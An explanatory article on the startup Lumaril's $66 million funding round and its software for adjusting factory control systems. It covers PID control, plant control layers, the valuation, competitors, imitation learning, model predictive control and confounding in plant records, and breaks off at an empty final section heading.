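# Lumaril's $66 million funding round and the use of AI to run factory controls

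## How factories are controlled today

Lumaril, a US startup, has raised $66 million in a round led by the investor Elad Gil, according to reports on 1 November 2026. The company makes software that connects to factories' existing control systems. It says the software learns from a plant's best operators and adjusts the machines itself.

Most plants that make plastics, chemicals or fuel already run largely under automatic control. Sensors take measurements, industrial computers adjust the equipment in response, and people choose the target values. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that they usually last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A startup that wants customers soon therefore has good reason to connect to the existing control systems rather than replace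 them.

### One temperature loop

A plastics extruder shows how factory controls are basically arranged. Pellets fall from a hopper into a hot steel barrel, where a turning screw pushes them forward as they melt. The melted plastic leaves through a shaped opening, called the die, as pipe, film or sheet. Electric heaters line the barrel in separate zones. In *Extruder Melt Temperature Control With Fuzzy Logic* (2011), Abeykoon, Li and colleagues ran polyethylene through a machine with four zones. In one test, they set the zones at 110, 130, 180 and 230 °C, from the hopper end to the die end. Each temperature is a set point, the target value that a controller is meant to hold.

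In the extruder zone set to 180 °C, a thermocouple, a pair of joined wires whose voltage varies with temperature, sits in the barrel wall. Its signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches or adjusts machines many times a second. The PLC converts the voltage to a temperature, compares it with 180 °C and calculates how much power the heater should get. A power switch delivers that power, heat spreads through the steel, the thermocouple's voltage rises, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback control because the result of each action feeds into the next calculation. Some extruders use a dedicated temperature controller instead of a PLC, but the loop is the same.

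The calculation itself is nearly always some version of PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook, cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used it. The formula is short:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫ e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error (the set point minus the measurement), and u is the controller's output, in this case heater power. The three K's are gains, constants that an engineer picks for each loop. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

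In this example, with values invented to keep the arithmetic easy, the zone reads 176 °C, 4 degrees below its target, and is warming by 0.1 °C a second. The proportional, integral and derivative gains are 5, 0.02 and 20, with power in per cent, and the past errors add up to 1,500 degree-seconds. The proportional term is 5 × 4 = 20%. The integral term is 0.02 × 1,500 = 30%. The derivative term is negative because the error is shrinking, 20 × −0.1 = −2%. The heater therefore gets 48% of full power. One second later, the error is 3.9 degrees, the running total is about 1,504, and the power drops to 47.6%.

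The integral term matters most near the target. With the proportional term alone, the heater would get no power at zero error, so the zone would cool and settle somewhere below 180 °C. Åström and Murray work through an example process in which proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave a permanent error of 50%, 33% and 17% of the change requested. Raising the gain further shrinks the error but makes the output swing, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. The integral term removes this error because the running total can supply power even when the present error is zero. In the example above, a total of 1,750 degree-seconds would hold the heater at 35% with the zone exactly on target.

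Adding up the error over time can also cause a problem called windup. If somebody asks for a large jump in temperature, the heater reaches its 100% limit, but the error keeps adding up. By the time the zone reaches the new target, the stored total is so large that the temperature overshoots. Well-designed controllers include a correction for this. Such details matter to anyone who plans to change set points from outside. As Åström and Murray point out, advanced control systems mostly work by sending set points to PID controllers in a lower layer, so their performance depends critically on how those controllers behave.

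### The layers of a plant

A large plant can have thousands of these loops. Field devices such as thermocouples, heaters, valves and motors form the bottom layer of the control system. The PLCs sit above them. Each PLC does the PID arithmetic and holds control logic, the program that determines how the controller responds to its inputs. On an extruder, the logic might keep the screw still until every zone is hot, since turning the screw through solid plastic can break it.

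Refineries and chemical works often use a distributed control system, in which local controllers around the site each run part of the process and a supervisory controller sends them set points and collects their data. PLCs can serve as the local controllers. Control loops can also be nested, with one supplying the set point for the next. The 2019 review *Augmented Reality, Cyber-Physical Systems, and Feedback Control for Additive Manufacturing* describes an extruder with seven PID loops for the temperatures along the barrel and an outer loop for the temperature at the exit.

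Operators work at screens that show the state of the process and let them enter new set points. A database called the historian records sensor readings, settings and events over time. Production planning at the top level determines which product a line will make, how much and when.

| Layer | What it does | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Measure and act on the process | Continuous |
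| PLCs or local controllers | Run control loops and control logic | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Supervisory control | Sends set points to the controllers below | Seconds to minutes |
| Operators' screens | Show the process and accept new settings | Minutes |
| Historian | Stores the record | Records continuously, controls nothing |
| Production planning | Chooses products, quantities and schedules | Hours to days |

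NIST gives a range of milliseconds to minutes for control loops as a whole, and the split between the layers varies from plant to plant. The material being processed also takes time to respond. In their model of the extruder, Abeykoon and colleagues assumed that a change in screw speed would take 10 seconds to affect the melt at the die, and a change in a barrel set point between 60 and 150 seconds, depending on the zone. When they changed the barrel temperatures, they gave the machine 15 minutes to settle. A faster computer would not shorten that wait, and an operator testing settings one at a time can try only a few in an hour.

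A safety system is separate from these layers. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous threshold, for instance by cutting power or shutting a valve. It has its own sensors, its own logic and often its own shut-off devices. If the extruder's barrel thermocouple fails and reads too low, the PID loop will keep adding heat, even though the loop itself is working correctly. A safety cut-out that relied on the same thermocouple would also miss the danger, which is why it needs its own.

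NIST notes that designers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from other controls, so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two or let them exchange data, though the safety part must still meet its own international standard. The older arrangement has an advantage for a plant that is about to let outside software adjust its machines, because the software has no path to the safety system that would have to respond if it made a serious mistake.

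### What outside software can reach

Software from another company can have three kinds of access to a plant, and they carry very different risks.

Reading data is the least risky way for AI software to work with factory controls. The software copies measurements from the historian database or the controllers and cannot move any equipment, so a poor analysis does no harm until somebody acts on it.

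If the software has access to set points, it can change an operator's setting from 180 to 183. The PID loop still runs the heater, and the control logic still applies, including any limits engineers have set on the values the PLC will accept. With sensible limits, a bad set point mostly results in bad plastic, but without them it could burn the polymer or damage the machine.

Rewriting control logic can change the limits themselves if they are part of the program. A faulty edit could remove the rule that keeps the screw from turning in a cold barrel. NIST says that plants must test software changes thoroughly and introduce them step by step, and that they often have to schedule stoppages days or weeks ahead. It also advises them to leave the key on a PLC in the "Run" position except when someone is programming it. On many models, that position blocks changes to the program but still lets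 operators' screens send new set points. A service that routinely rewrites logic fits awkwardly with this practice, because someone has to turn the key to allow the changes.

Lumaril has described its product as having all three. An earlier version of its website says that the software connects to control systems for data, "directly adjusts PLC set points, updates control logic" and coordinates labour. It does not say who tests or approves changes to the logic, which is the first thing a plant's control engineer would want to know. There may also be a commercial problem. NIST warns that a plant can lose its equipment vendor's support if it installs other companies' applications without the vendor's approval.

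Software with access to set points can work in two modes. In advisory mode, it recommends a setting and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, it changes the setting itself and responds to the result, without a person entering each change. The heater loop described above is already a closed loop in the textbook sense, but vendors of optimisation software use the term for the layer above, where a person or a program chooses the heater's set point of 180. Model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the next settings, has long worked at that level.

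Advisory mode is the usual starting point. Imubit's *industrial intelligence meets ai*, a page from a company that sells such software, recommends that plants begin there and compare the software's recommendations with historian data before letting it write set points directly. This is sensible advice, but the historian only records what happened under the operators' settings, so the comparison leaves plants guessing how the software's settings would have performed until somebody tries them.

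Operators can also take control back. Åström and Murray describe the ordinary switch between automatic and manual control, and a way to wire the controller so that its output follows the operator's during manual control, which prevents a jolt when automatic control resumes. Software that writes set points needs a similar handover. If its connection drops, operators will normally want the PLC to keep the last good set point or return to one they trust.

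### Why working controls can leave output on the table

On an extrusion line, people still make most of the choices that determine how well the line runs. They set the zone temperatures and the screw speed, which the extruder maker Davis-Standard (2021) treats as the machine's two critical control functions. They also decide when to change a clogged filter, how to restart the line after a stop, and what to do when a new batch of pellets melts differently from the last one. The controllers hold whatever values they are given. A PLC would hold 170 °C as steadily as 180 °C, and its PID formula does not account for which temperature makes better pipe.

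Throughput and yield measure how good the choices are. Throughput is the amount of material a plant processes per unit of time, and yield is the share that becomes saleable product. Raising one often lowers the other. For example, a production line might process 500 kg an hour at a yield of 95%, which gives 475 kg of good pipe. At 550 kg an hour, the yield might fall to 90%, but the line would still make more good pipe, 495 kg. At 600 kg an hour and a yield of 78%, it would make only 468 kg and much more scrap. The best speed is somewhere in between, and it changes with the material, the weather and the wear on the machine.

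*Single Screw Extrusion Control* (Abeykoon, 2016), a review of several decades of work, found that most plastic extruders control only screw speed and barrel temperature, using thermocouples on the barrel or die wall to measure temperature. Few control methods used the quality of the melt itself, probably because it is difficult to measure across the flow without disturbing it. In 2011 experiments, Abeykoon and colleagues measured the melt temperature at fifteen positions across the flow with a mesh of thermocouples, but they judged the mesh impractical for production because it wears out and obstructs the plastic. So every zone on the control screen can be at its set point while the melt at the die is uneven.

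Operators respond to that uncertainty with caution. The melt temperature becomes less even as the screw turns faster, so plants normally run extruders at conservative rates, according to the same paper, even though this is less energy efficient. The settings also interact. A faster screw generates more heat through friction, so barrel temperatures that suit one speed may be wrong for another, and separate PID loops for each zone can't coordinate the changes. Abeykoon and colleagues designed a controller that uses 30 if-then rules to adjust screw speed and all four zone temperatures together. It worked in simulation, which is encouraging but weak evidence of what a factory would gain.

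Lumaril makes much the same diagnosis, saying that yield and throughput at complex plants "fall short of true capacity despite PLC-driven control systems". The engineering literature makes this easy to believe, at least for extrusion, but the size and cause of the shortfall are less clear. Some of it may come from sticking valves, badly tuned loops or sensors that have drifted, which need a technician more than better set points. And if the cooling bath downstream is already at its limit, choosing better temperatures won't make the line produce more pipe.

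## The funding round, the company and its rivals

Lumaril's round is a Series A, usually the first large sum a startup raises after a smaller seed round for its early work. Elad Gil, a Silicon Valley investor who had already put money into the company, led the round. Felicis, Pax Ventures, Koch Disruptive Technologies, Lux Capital and General Catalyst also took part. The deal valued Lumaril at $400 million. Coverage of the round relies on two accounts, the founders' launch post on Substack and a report in The Wall Street Journal, so other articles that repeat the figures add little confirmation.

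Lux Capital and General Catalyst, both US venture capital firms, had co-led the seed round. Lux dates its investment in Lumaril to 2025, which would put the two rounds less than two years apart.

At least three of the six investors therefore owned part of Lumaril before this round. They have probably seen more of its early work than any outsider has, so their decision to buy again is a good sign. It is only a mild one, because a higher share price also raises the paper value of the shares they already held.

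Koch Disruptive Technologies, the venture arm of Koch, probably has the best access to people who run plants. Koch is a private US conglomerate that owns oil refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. It could try the software on its own equipment and compare the output with its own records. Such a test would be much better evidence than an investment, but Lumaril has not named a Koch plant among its customers.

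### The founders and the first customers

Ben Duffield and Mark Elliot founded Lumaril. Their earlier careers are harder to establish. Patent Leaderboard's *Benjamin Duffield*, a listing of US patents by inventor, lists a Benjamin Duffield and a Mark Elliot as co-inventors of "User interface based variable machine modeling", a patent that Palantir, the US data analysis company, received in April 2024. The same Duffield has another Palantir patent, from October 2024, on displaying and processing time-series data, the kind of record that a factory historian keeps.

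Two matching names on a patent about modelling machines are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the listing doesn't connect either inventor with Lumaril, so a Palantir background is only a reasonable guess. If the guess is right, the founders would know how to get data out of large organisations' old systems, which is a good part of Lumaril's job, but they may never have run a chemical reactor or tuned a control loop.

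Lumaril has named two customers. Ultra-Poly is a plastics recycler in Pennsylvania that turns scrap into pellets for other manufacturers to melt and shape. The Arthur Companies is an agricultural business in North Dakota whose work includes buying, storing and shipping grain.

Plastic recyclers and grain elevators both take in material that varies from load to load. Scrap plastic varies in how it melts and how much dirt it contains. Grain varies in moisture, and an elevator has to dry wet grain before storing it. Grain that is dried too little can spoil, while drying it too much wastes fuel and leaves the elevator with less weight to sell. Lumaril says that its system will "manage variability across inputs, environments, and operators".

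The company wants to work in manufacturing, chemicals, biologics (medicines made with living cells) and oil and gas, a wider range than its customer list covers. A good result with recycled plastic would be only weak evidence that its approach would work in biologics, where a mistake can ruin a batch of medicine and regulators expect the manufacturer to justify changes to its process.

Lumaril has not disclosed its revenue, the number of plants that use its software or any measured results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether $400 million is a high price for its current business, or whether its software is in routine use or still in a few trials.

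### What the $400 million means

In a Series A, a company normally creates new shares and sells them to investors. Its valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Investors quote this figure either pre-money, which excludes the new cash, or post-money, which includes it. It is unclear whether Lumaril's $400 million valuation is pre-money or post-money.

If the $400 million valuation is post-money, investors got 16.5% of the company (66/400), which was worth $334 million before the round. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $466 million after the round, and investors got about 14.2% (66/466).

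This example uses an invented share count to show where the difference comes from. Suppose Lumaril had 83.5 million shares before the round. At a post-money valuation of $400 million, each share would be worth $4, so $66 million would buy 16.5 million new shares, or 16.5% of the company. At a pre-money valuation of $400 million, each share would cost about $4.79, and the same money would buy only 13.8 million, or about 14.2%. These percentages cover only the shares sold in this round. Gil, Lux and General Catalyst also hold shares from earlier, so their total stakes are larger than what they bought in this round.

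Neither figure is what somebody would pay for the whole company, since both treat every share as equally valuable, which is rarely true. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which typically entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Lumaril's share terms are not public, but if its new shares work this way and the company later sold for $100 million, the buyers in this round could take back their $66 million instead of the $16.5 million that their 16.5% stake would bring. The founders, employees and seed investors would share the rest. A new investor can therefore agree to a high valuation and still have some protection if it turns out to be wrong.

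The price mostly reflects what investors hope the company will become. Venture funds lose money on many of their investments, so they look for a few that could return at least ten times the money. Ten times this round would be $660 million. If the buyers start with 16.5% of Lumaril and later funding rounds shrink their stake to 10%, the company would have to be worth $6.6 billion for them to get that return. At a valuation of ten times annual revenue, it would need revenue of $660 million a year, or 660 plants paying an average of $1 million a year each.

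All three assumptions are rough. A refinery might pay several times as much as a grain elevator, especially if Lumaril charges for results. But the investors are clearly betting on hundreds of plants rather than a few dozen, and Lumaril has named two customers. To reach hundreds of plants, it would have to install its software in very different factories without sending a large team of engineers to each one for months.

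### Other companies after the same factories

Several startups raised money for factory AI in 2026, but they mostly sell different things.

Arrakis, of London and Paris, was seven months old when Fortune reported that it had raised $38 million, including a $30 million Series A led by Blossom Capital (Kahn, 2026). It is building what it calls an AI "operating system" for industrial companies, with software agents for aerospace, energy, logistics and manufacturing. ChinaTechNews' *Startup Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million in funding* (2026), a repost of the Fortune story, gives a post-money valuation of $140 million, which means the Series A investors bought about 21% of the company. Lumaril raised more than twice as much in its Series A and gave up a smaller share.

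Rafael Quintanilla, who runs Arrakis, used to be a vice president at Accel, the venture firm that led Arrakis's seed round. He argues that most AI investment has gone to the 30% of workers who sit at desks, while many more jobs involve making and moving goods. He describes fairly where the money went, but the number of workers is a poor measure of Lumaril's market. A refinery with a few dozen people on shift can process oil worth an enormous amount. Software that raises the refinery's yield by 1% could be worth more than software that saves each of those workers an hour a day.

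Limitless Labs, an Israeli company, uses AI to program CNC (computer numerical control) machines, which cut metal. Each new part needs a new program that sets the tools, their paths and the cutting speeds. *Limitless Labs raises $20M to bring AI to the factory floor* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dell and the venture firm Square Peg co-led the round, and that the company already programs parts for the rocket company Blue Origin and for Formula 1. Most of this work happens before the machine starts cutting, whereas Lumaril's software is supposed to adjust a process while it runs.

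Harmoni addresses much more basic problems. It makes tablets that attach magnetically to factory machines, including some from the Second World War. According to Harmoni, workers use them to clock in, read instructions, track jobs and report problems. Shokoufeh Mirzaei, a professor of industrial engineering at Cal Poly Pomona, says in the same account that many small and midsize US factories lack basic analytics. A 1940s lathe has no PLC to connect to, and a factory that keeps no record of its settings has little data for software to learn from. Many such factories would need new sensors and controllers before they could use Lumaril's product.

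The British company Applied Computing is more similar to Lumaril. It raised £9 million in seed funding for Orbital, a platform that combines several kinds of AI model. Mundell, in *AI startup driven by Imperial alumni closes £9m seed funding round*, says engineers use Orbital to query data from refineries and chemical plants and look for efficiencies. This use is closer to advisory mode, whereas Lumaril wants to work in closed loop.

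| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Part of factory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumaril | $66 million Series A | $400 million | Adjusting processes in existing plants |
| Foundry | $100 million | – | Autonomous factories with AI-powered robots |
| Arrakis | $38 million, including a $30 million Series A | $140 million post-money | Software agents for industrial companies |
| Limitless Labs | $20 million | – | Programming CNC machines |
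| Applied Computing | £9 million seed | – | Finding efficiencies in refineries and chemical plants |
| Harmoni | – | – | Instructions, job tracking and problem reports at the machine |

Lumaril's most direct competitors, which are not in the table, are Imubit, Honeywell and AspenTech. Imubit already sells software that can write set points to a running plant. Honeywell and AspenTech have sold model predictive control to refineries and chemical works for decades. Honeywell also makes the control systems themselves, so a newcomer has to beat both its software and the convenience of getting controllers, optimisation software and support from one supplier.

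Lumaril may have an easier time at plants its rivals have neglected. Building a good process model takes expensive engineering work, which a large refinery can easily justify but a plastics recycler or grain elevator often can't. If Lumaril can learn a plant's behaviour from its data and operators with much less of this work, it could serve customers who find the older methods too expensive. Its two named customers fit that idea. However, the customers for whom Lumaril faces the least competition may also have the smallest budgets.

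### Improve old factories or build new ones

Lumaril is betting that existing factories can produce more, while Foundry is betting on new, highly automated ones. The reasoning for new factories, according to The Information's *Foundry Raises $100 Million for Autonomous Factories*, is that large companies have found they get more from AI agents by rethinking processes from scratch than by automating existing ones, and manufacturers are starting to learn the same about robots.

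The switch from steam to electricity in American factories offers some support for this. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, largely in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in 1990. An owner who adds AI to an old production line may be making the same mistake, because the layout, the machines and the division of jobs date from a time when people made every decision.

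A company that builds factories can also put sensors where the software needs them, use the same equipment at every site and copy a design that works. Lumaril will have to deal with whatever controllers, wiring and undocumented repairs it finds at each plant. If the builder also owns the factory, it keeps all the profit from a better process, while a software supplier gets a fee.

Rethinking an office process mainly takes staff time, but rethinking a factory means buying land and machines and spending months or years on construction. A hundred million dollars is a great deal for a software startup, but a large chemical plant can cost billions. A new factory also needs permits, trained staff and customers who trust its product, all of which an old one already has. Electricity is evidence both for and against rebuilding factories, since its gains took decades to arrive, partly because owners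 were sensibly reluctant to scrap buildings and machines that still worked.

Adidas tried the new-factory approach when it opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Germany and the United States, to make shoes quickly and close to its customers. In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of their technology at existing suppliers in Asia. The case shows that a company can learn something useful in a new factory and then find that it is best used in an old one. But this was one failure in one industry, and robots have improved a great deal since then, so it doesn't settle the question.

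The better bet probably depends on what a factory makes. In assembly work, people pick up parts, carry them and fit them together, so robots and a new layout could change almost everything about the job. In a chemical plant, pumps and pipes already move the material, few people handle it, and a robot would not speed up the reaction. The gains have to come from better temperatures, flows and timing, which software can change without rebuilding the plant. Lumaril has mostly chosen industries of this second kind, so its bet makes more sense than it would in a shoe factory.

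The bet's main weakness is that old equipment limits how much the software can gain. If a line already produces 90% of what its machines can physically deliver, perfect decisions would add at most 11% to its output, compared with 43% for a line at 70%. Lumaril's value to a customer therefore depends heavily on how close the plant already is to its machines' limit, which it may not know until it has tried the software.

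Lumaril is on friendly terms with Arda, another startup working on AI for factories, and has publicly thanked its founder, Bob McGrew. McGrew was previously OpenAI's chief research officer and, before that, an early engineer at Palantir. If Duffield and Elliot did come from Palantir, they may know him from there.

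## How Lumaril says its software works

Lumaril says its software plugs into a plant's existing controls, builds a continuous model of the plant, learns from the best operators and adjusts settings in real time. The company hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell how the software does any of this. But control engineers already do similar things, at least in part, and their techniques give a fair idea of how such software could work and where it could go wrong.

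### What the company has said

The earlier web page in Lumaril's name, the one that mentions control logic and labour, also describes using ordinary cameras and microphones to pick up what the plant's instruments miss. The page is undated and sits at a web host's generic address, where anyone could have put it, so it may not be the company's. It probably is, since it fits the company's newer description and its investor's, but claims that appear only there deserve less weight. One of them is that the software updates control logic, the riskiest kind of access. The newer description leaves this out, perhaps because Lumaril dropped the idea or because the description is shorter.

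Lux Capital describes the product as "codifying operator expertise" and using event-driven data to make decisions in near-real time. The difference between real time and near-real time hardly matters in most plants, since the PLC still handles anything that needs a fast response.

The mention of events is more informative. An event is something that happens at a particular moment, such as an operator changing a set point, an alarm sounding, a pump stopping or a new batch starting. Software that learns from operators needs both regular sensor readings, which show the state of the plant, and events, which show how people responded.

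Lumaril also offers Monocle, an AI-enabled historian, for free. Installing it carries little operational risk for a plant. Giving it away probably makes commercial sense for Lumaril, which gets connected to the plant and can look for differences between shifts before asking to let its software change set points. There may also be a technical reason, since many historians save space by discarding readings that barely change. This doesn't harm a trend chart, but it can erase the small movements that show how a plant responds to its settings. A historian built for machine learning could keep them. Before installing Monocle, a plant would want to know where its data goes and whether Lumaril may use that data to train software for the plant's competitors.

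### Copying the best operators

The simplest way for software to learn from operators is to copy them, which researchers call imitation learning. The plant's records contain the conditions x at each moment, such as temperatures, moisture and motor load, and the settings u that an operator chose. The software fits a policy π(x), a formula that turns conditions into settings and is often a neural network. Training adjusts π to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the operator's settings and the policy's, Σ(u − π(x))², across all the recorded moments.

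According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method works without access to the expert's internal decision-making, so operators don't have to explain their choices. It is also safer than letting software learn by trial and error on real equipment, especially in a chemical plant, where mistakes could do serious damage. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), engineers chose human demonstrations for their factory robots because trial and error had repeatedly damaged soldering-iron tips and cable tips.

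A hypothetical plant shows what copying can and can't achieve. The plant can run at three feed rates, and its yield depends on the rate and on whether the material is dry or wet.

| Feed rate | Yield, dry | Good product, dry | Yield, wet | Good product, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg/h | 95% | 950 kg/h | 92% | 920 kg/h |
| 1,100 kg/h | 90% | 990 kg/h | 82% | 902 kg/h |
| 1,200 kg/h | 80% | 960 kg/h | – | – |

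If the plant's best operator always runs at 1,000 kg an hour, software that copies the operator perfectly will make 950 kg an hour from dry material. Running at 1,100 would make 990, but the training does not reward higher output, because it measures only how closely π matches the operator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, gives replicating the expert's behaviour as the main objective.

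A copy sometimes outperforms every operator it learned from. Suppose one operator runs a machine at 1,000 and another runs it at 1,200 in the same conditions. The setting with the smallest squared differences from theirs is the average, 1,100, which may be the best of the three speeds. But if the machine shook badly at 1,100 and both operators had learned to avoid it, averaging would pick the worst speed. A copy can also combine one operator's skill with wet material and another's with dry, and it doesn't get tired. None of these advantages is a reliable way to find a setting that nobody has used.

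Copying operators could still be worth a lot. The earlier web page in Lumaril's name carries the promise that "every operator is your best operator", and good imitation would deliver almost exactly that. If the average operator made 900 kg an hour and the best made 950, bringing everyone up to the best operator's rate would raise the plant's output by 5.6%.

The software would first have to identify the best operator. The person with the highest yield may just have had the driest material, so the software would have to compare operators who worked under similar conditions. It can do that only if the records show those conditions.

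### Choosing settings with a process model

To find the extra 40 kg an hour, the software has to predict what would happen at settings the operator didn't choose. That is the job of a process model:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

The function f takes the present conditions x, the settings u and the disturbances d, and gives the conditions one step later. Disturbances are inputs that the controller doesn't choose, such as the weather or the moisture of the incoming material. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) starts from essentially the same equation. Engineers can derive f from physics, fit it to plant records, or train a neural network to correct the errors of a physics-based model.

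Lumaril's "continuous model" could mean a model that runs all the time or one that the software keeps refitting to new data. Without refitting, a model becomes less accurate as machines wear and suppliers change. Automatic refitting needs its own checks, because a week of data from a faulty sensor can also make the model less accurate.

Model predictive control uses f to choose the settings. At each step, it searches for the sequence of settings with the highest predicted value over a period ahead, perhaps the next 30 minutes:

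maximise Σ (p × good product − c × feed), subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0

Here p is the price of a kilogram of product and c is the cost of a kilogram of feed. The function g expresses the limits. For example, "motor load − 95 ≤ 0" keeps the motor at or below 95% of its maximum load. The controller sends only the first setting in the sequence to the plant. Then it takes new measurements and plans again, so it can correct a poor prediction before acting on the rest of the plan.

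Suppose the line in the invented plant is running at 1,100 kg/h when an upstream sensor detects wet material, which will soon lower the best rate to 1,000. If the limits allow a change of only 20 kg/h each minute, the plan might be 1,080, 1,060, 1,040, 1,020 and then 1,000. The controller sends 1,080. A minute later, a new reading shows that the material is only slightly damp, and the revised plan stops at 1,060.

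The prices matter because making more product does not always make more profit. On dry material, raising the feed rate from 1,000 to 1,100 kg an hour makes 40 kg more product an hour. If feed costs $0.30 a kilogram, product sells for $1.20 and waste is worthless, the plant earns another $48 an hour and spends another $30, so its profit rises by $18. If feed costs $0.60, its profit falls by $12 an hour. A plastics recycler with cheap scrap would therefore want to run fast more often than a maker of expensive chemicals.

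Some of the gain may also be possible without continuous adjustment. Suppose a third of the material is wet. A plant that always runs at 1,000 averages 940 kg of good product an hour. Always running at 1,100 gives about 961, and switching between the two rates gives about 967. In this example, an engineer could get more than three quarters of the gain by running some trials and changing one fixed setting. A real plant has many more settings and kinds of material, which favours the software, but a customer should still compare the software's results with those from a well-chosen fixed setting, as well as with how the plant ran last year.

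Lumaril could combine copying operators with a process model. The operators' policy could supply a sensible starting plan. The software could then use the model to search for improvements within the range of settings the operators have used, where there is data to support the model's predictions. This would fit all four of Lumaril's claims, but so would several other designs.

### What happens when the model is wrong

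Model predictive control can make a model's errors more harmful, because it picks whichever settings have the best predicted result. Some settings will look good only because the model is wrong about them. The usual defences are limits on the search and frequent new measurements.

Simulations can easily hide this problem. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) tests a learned model on slug flow, in which gas and liquid surge through a pipe in turns. The controller planned a new sequence of moves every tenth of a second for 30 seconds and applied a smoothed version of the first move. But the learned model also simulated the pipe, so its predictions matched the pipe's behavior perfectly. The test shows that the control loop runs, but it can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

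Errors also build up when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026), a model that predicted temperature one step at a time was off by 29 K at the first step and 80 K at the fifth. A model that predicted the whole period at once was off by about 15 K throughout on the same data. In a simulated process, the step-by-step model kept the temperature below its upper limit only through overly conservative control, and failed to keep it in the target range. Predicting ten steps ahead instead of three increased the computing time from 29 to 90 milliseconds, with no measurable benefit over predicting five.

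Drying is closer to the work of Lumaril's grain customer. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) compares several models in a simulated controller that sets the hot-air temperature to control the product's moisture. Over 1,000 steps, the controller broke its limits 12.5% of the time with a physics model, 7.8% with a neural network and 1.2% with the best combination of physics and learning. A different design that also learned a correction did worst, at 15.2%, so adding AI to a good physics model does not guarantee improvement.

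Records from real production make a somewhat better test. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tested a learning controller in simulated advisory mode on 16 production batches left out of its initial training. It measured quality with Cpk, the distance from the average to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. Manufacturers usually want at least 1.33. Under the plant's existing control, the median Cpk for moisture at the outlet was well below 1. The new controller's predicted results were much better, but it never controlled a batch.

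The strongest evidence of routine use comes from indoor farming. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (2026) covers more than 30 commercial growing facilities in the United States between 2017 and 2024. The system controls vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how strongly the air draws water from plants, and uses a neural network to adjust its PID controllers. Its developers compared facilities with the same crop and climate but different controls. The total control error was 4.8 with separate PID loops, 3.9 when operators also received alerts, 2.1 when one loop supplied set points to the others, and 1.4 with the neural network added.

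The network accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement, and rearranging ordinary control loops for more than half. The facilities weren't assigned their controls at random, and owners who buy advanced controls may run their sites better anyway. Steadier air also doesn't necessarily mean a bigger crop. Still, seven years in working facilities is much better evidence that learned control can be practical than another simulation would be.

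### When plant records mislead

A process model can fit the records very well and still recommend the wrong settings. Operators change settings for reasons that often affect the result too, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In the invented plant, suppose that operators run the heaters at 180 °C for dry material and 190 °C for wet, because wet material needs more heat. At 1,100 kg an hour, the share of material wasted would be:

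| Material | At 180 °C | At 190 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10% (recorded) | 12% (never tried) |
| Wet | 25% (never tried) | 18% (recorded) |

If the historian doesn't record moisture, its data show only that waste was 10% at 180 °C and 18% at 190 °C. A naive model would predict that ten degrees of extra heat waste another 8% of the material, and would recommend turning the heat down. The operators were right to run wet material hotter, because turning the heat down would raise its waste from 18% to 25%, a loss of 77 kg of good product an hour.

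Extra sensors can help by measuring what the operators were responding to. With a moisture meter, the software could identify which row of the table applies. Cameras and microphones could record other clues, such as the dull-looking plastic or rough-sounding bearing that may lead an operator to slow a line. Without a record of these, the slowdown appears to have no cause. The claim about cameras and microphones is therefore one of the more sensible parts of the earlier web page.

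But sensors don't fill the two empty cells. If wet material always runs at 190 °C and dry always at 180 °C, even ten years of records can't separate the effect of heat from the effect of moisture. For methods that design a controller directly from data, the tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues includes a formal version of this requirement, called a rank condition. It roughly means that the recorded conditions and settings must vary enough, and independently enough, to show how the plant responds.

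Some of that variation comes from differences between operators. One may run wet material at 186 °C and another at 192 °C. Lumaril wants to remove such differences, which makes sense for production. But they also make the records informative, so the software will learn much less from new records once every shift follows the same policy.

The plant can create the variation on purpose with small tests. On wet material, it could switch between 190 and 187 °C at times set by a coin toss, so that neither the material nor the operator's judgement affects the choice. If waste changes steadily between the values in the table, the lower setting would waste another 2.1% of the feed, or about 23 kg an hour. If hourly waste has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and each hour is independent of the others, the plant would need about 37 hours at each setting to see the difference clearly. The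 test would waste about 850 kg of good product, slightly less than one hour's output. That is a small loss for a reliable result, but the test would answer only one question about one setting, and the plant would have to wait until it had 74 hours' worth of wet material.

Researchers often avoid confounding by collecting test data from the start. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, trained prediction models for a greenhouse about half a metre wide by running its two controls, a heater and a fan, through sequences fixed in advance. They recorded 15 runs averaging 212 minutes, or 53 hours in all. A factory has far more controls and can't stop production to try them all, so Lumaril would have to rely mostly on ordinary records and add tests where the records leave an important question open. Customers could usefully ask whether Lumaril runs such tests.

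### Language models in process control

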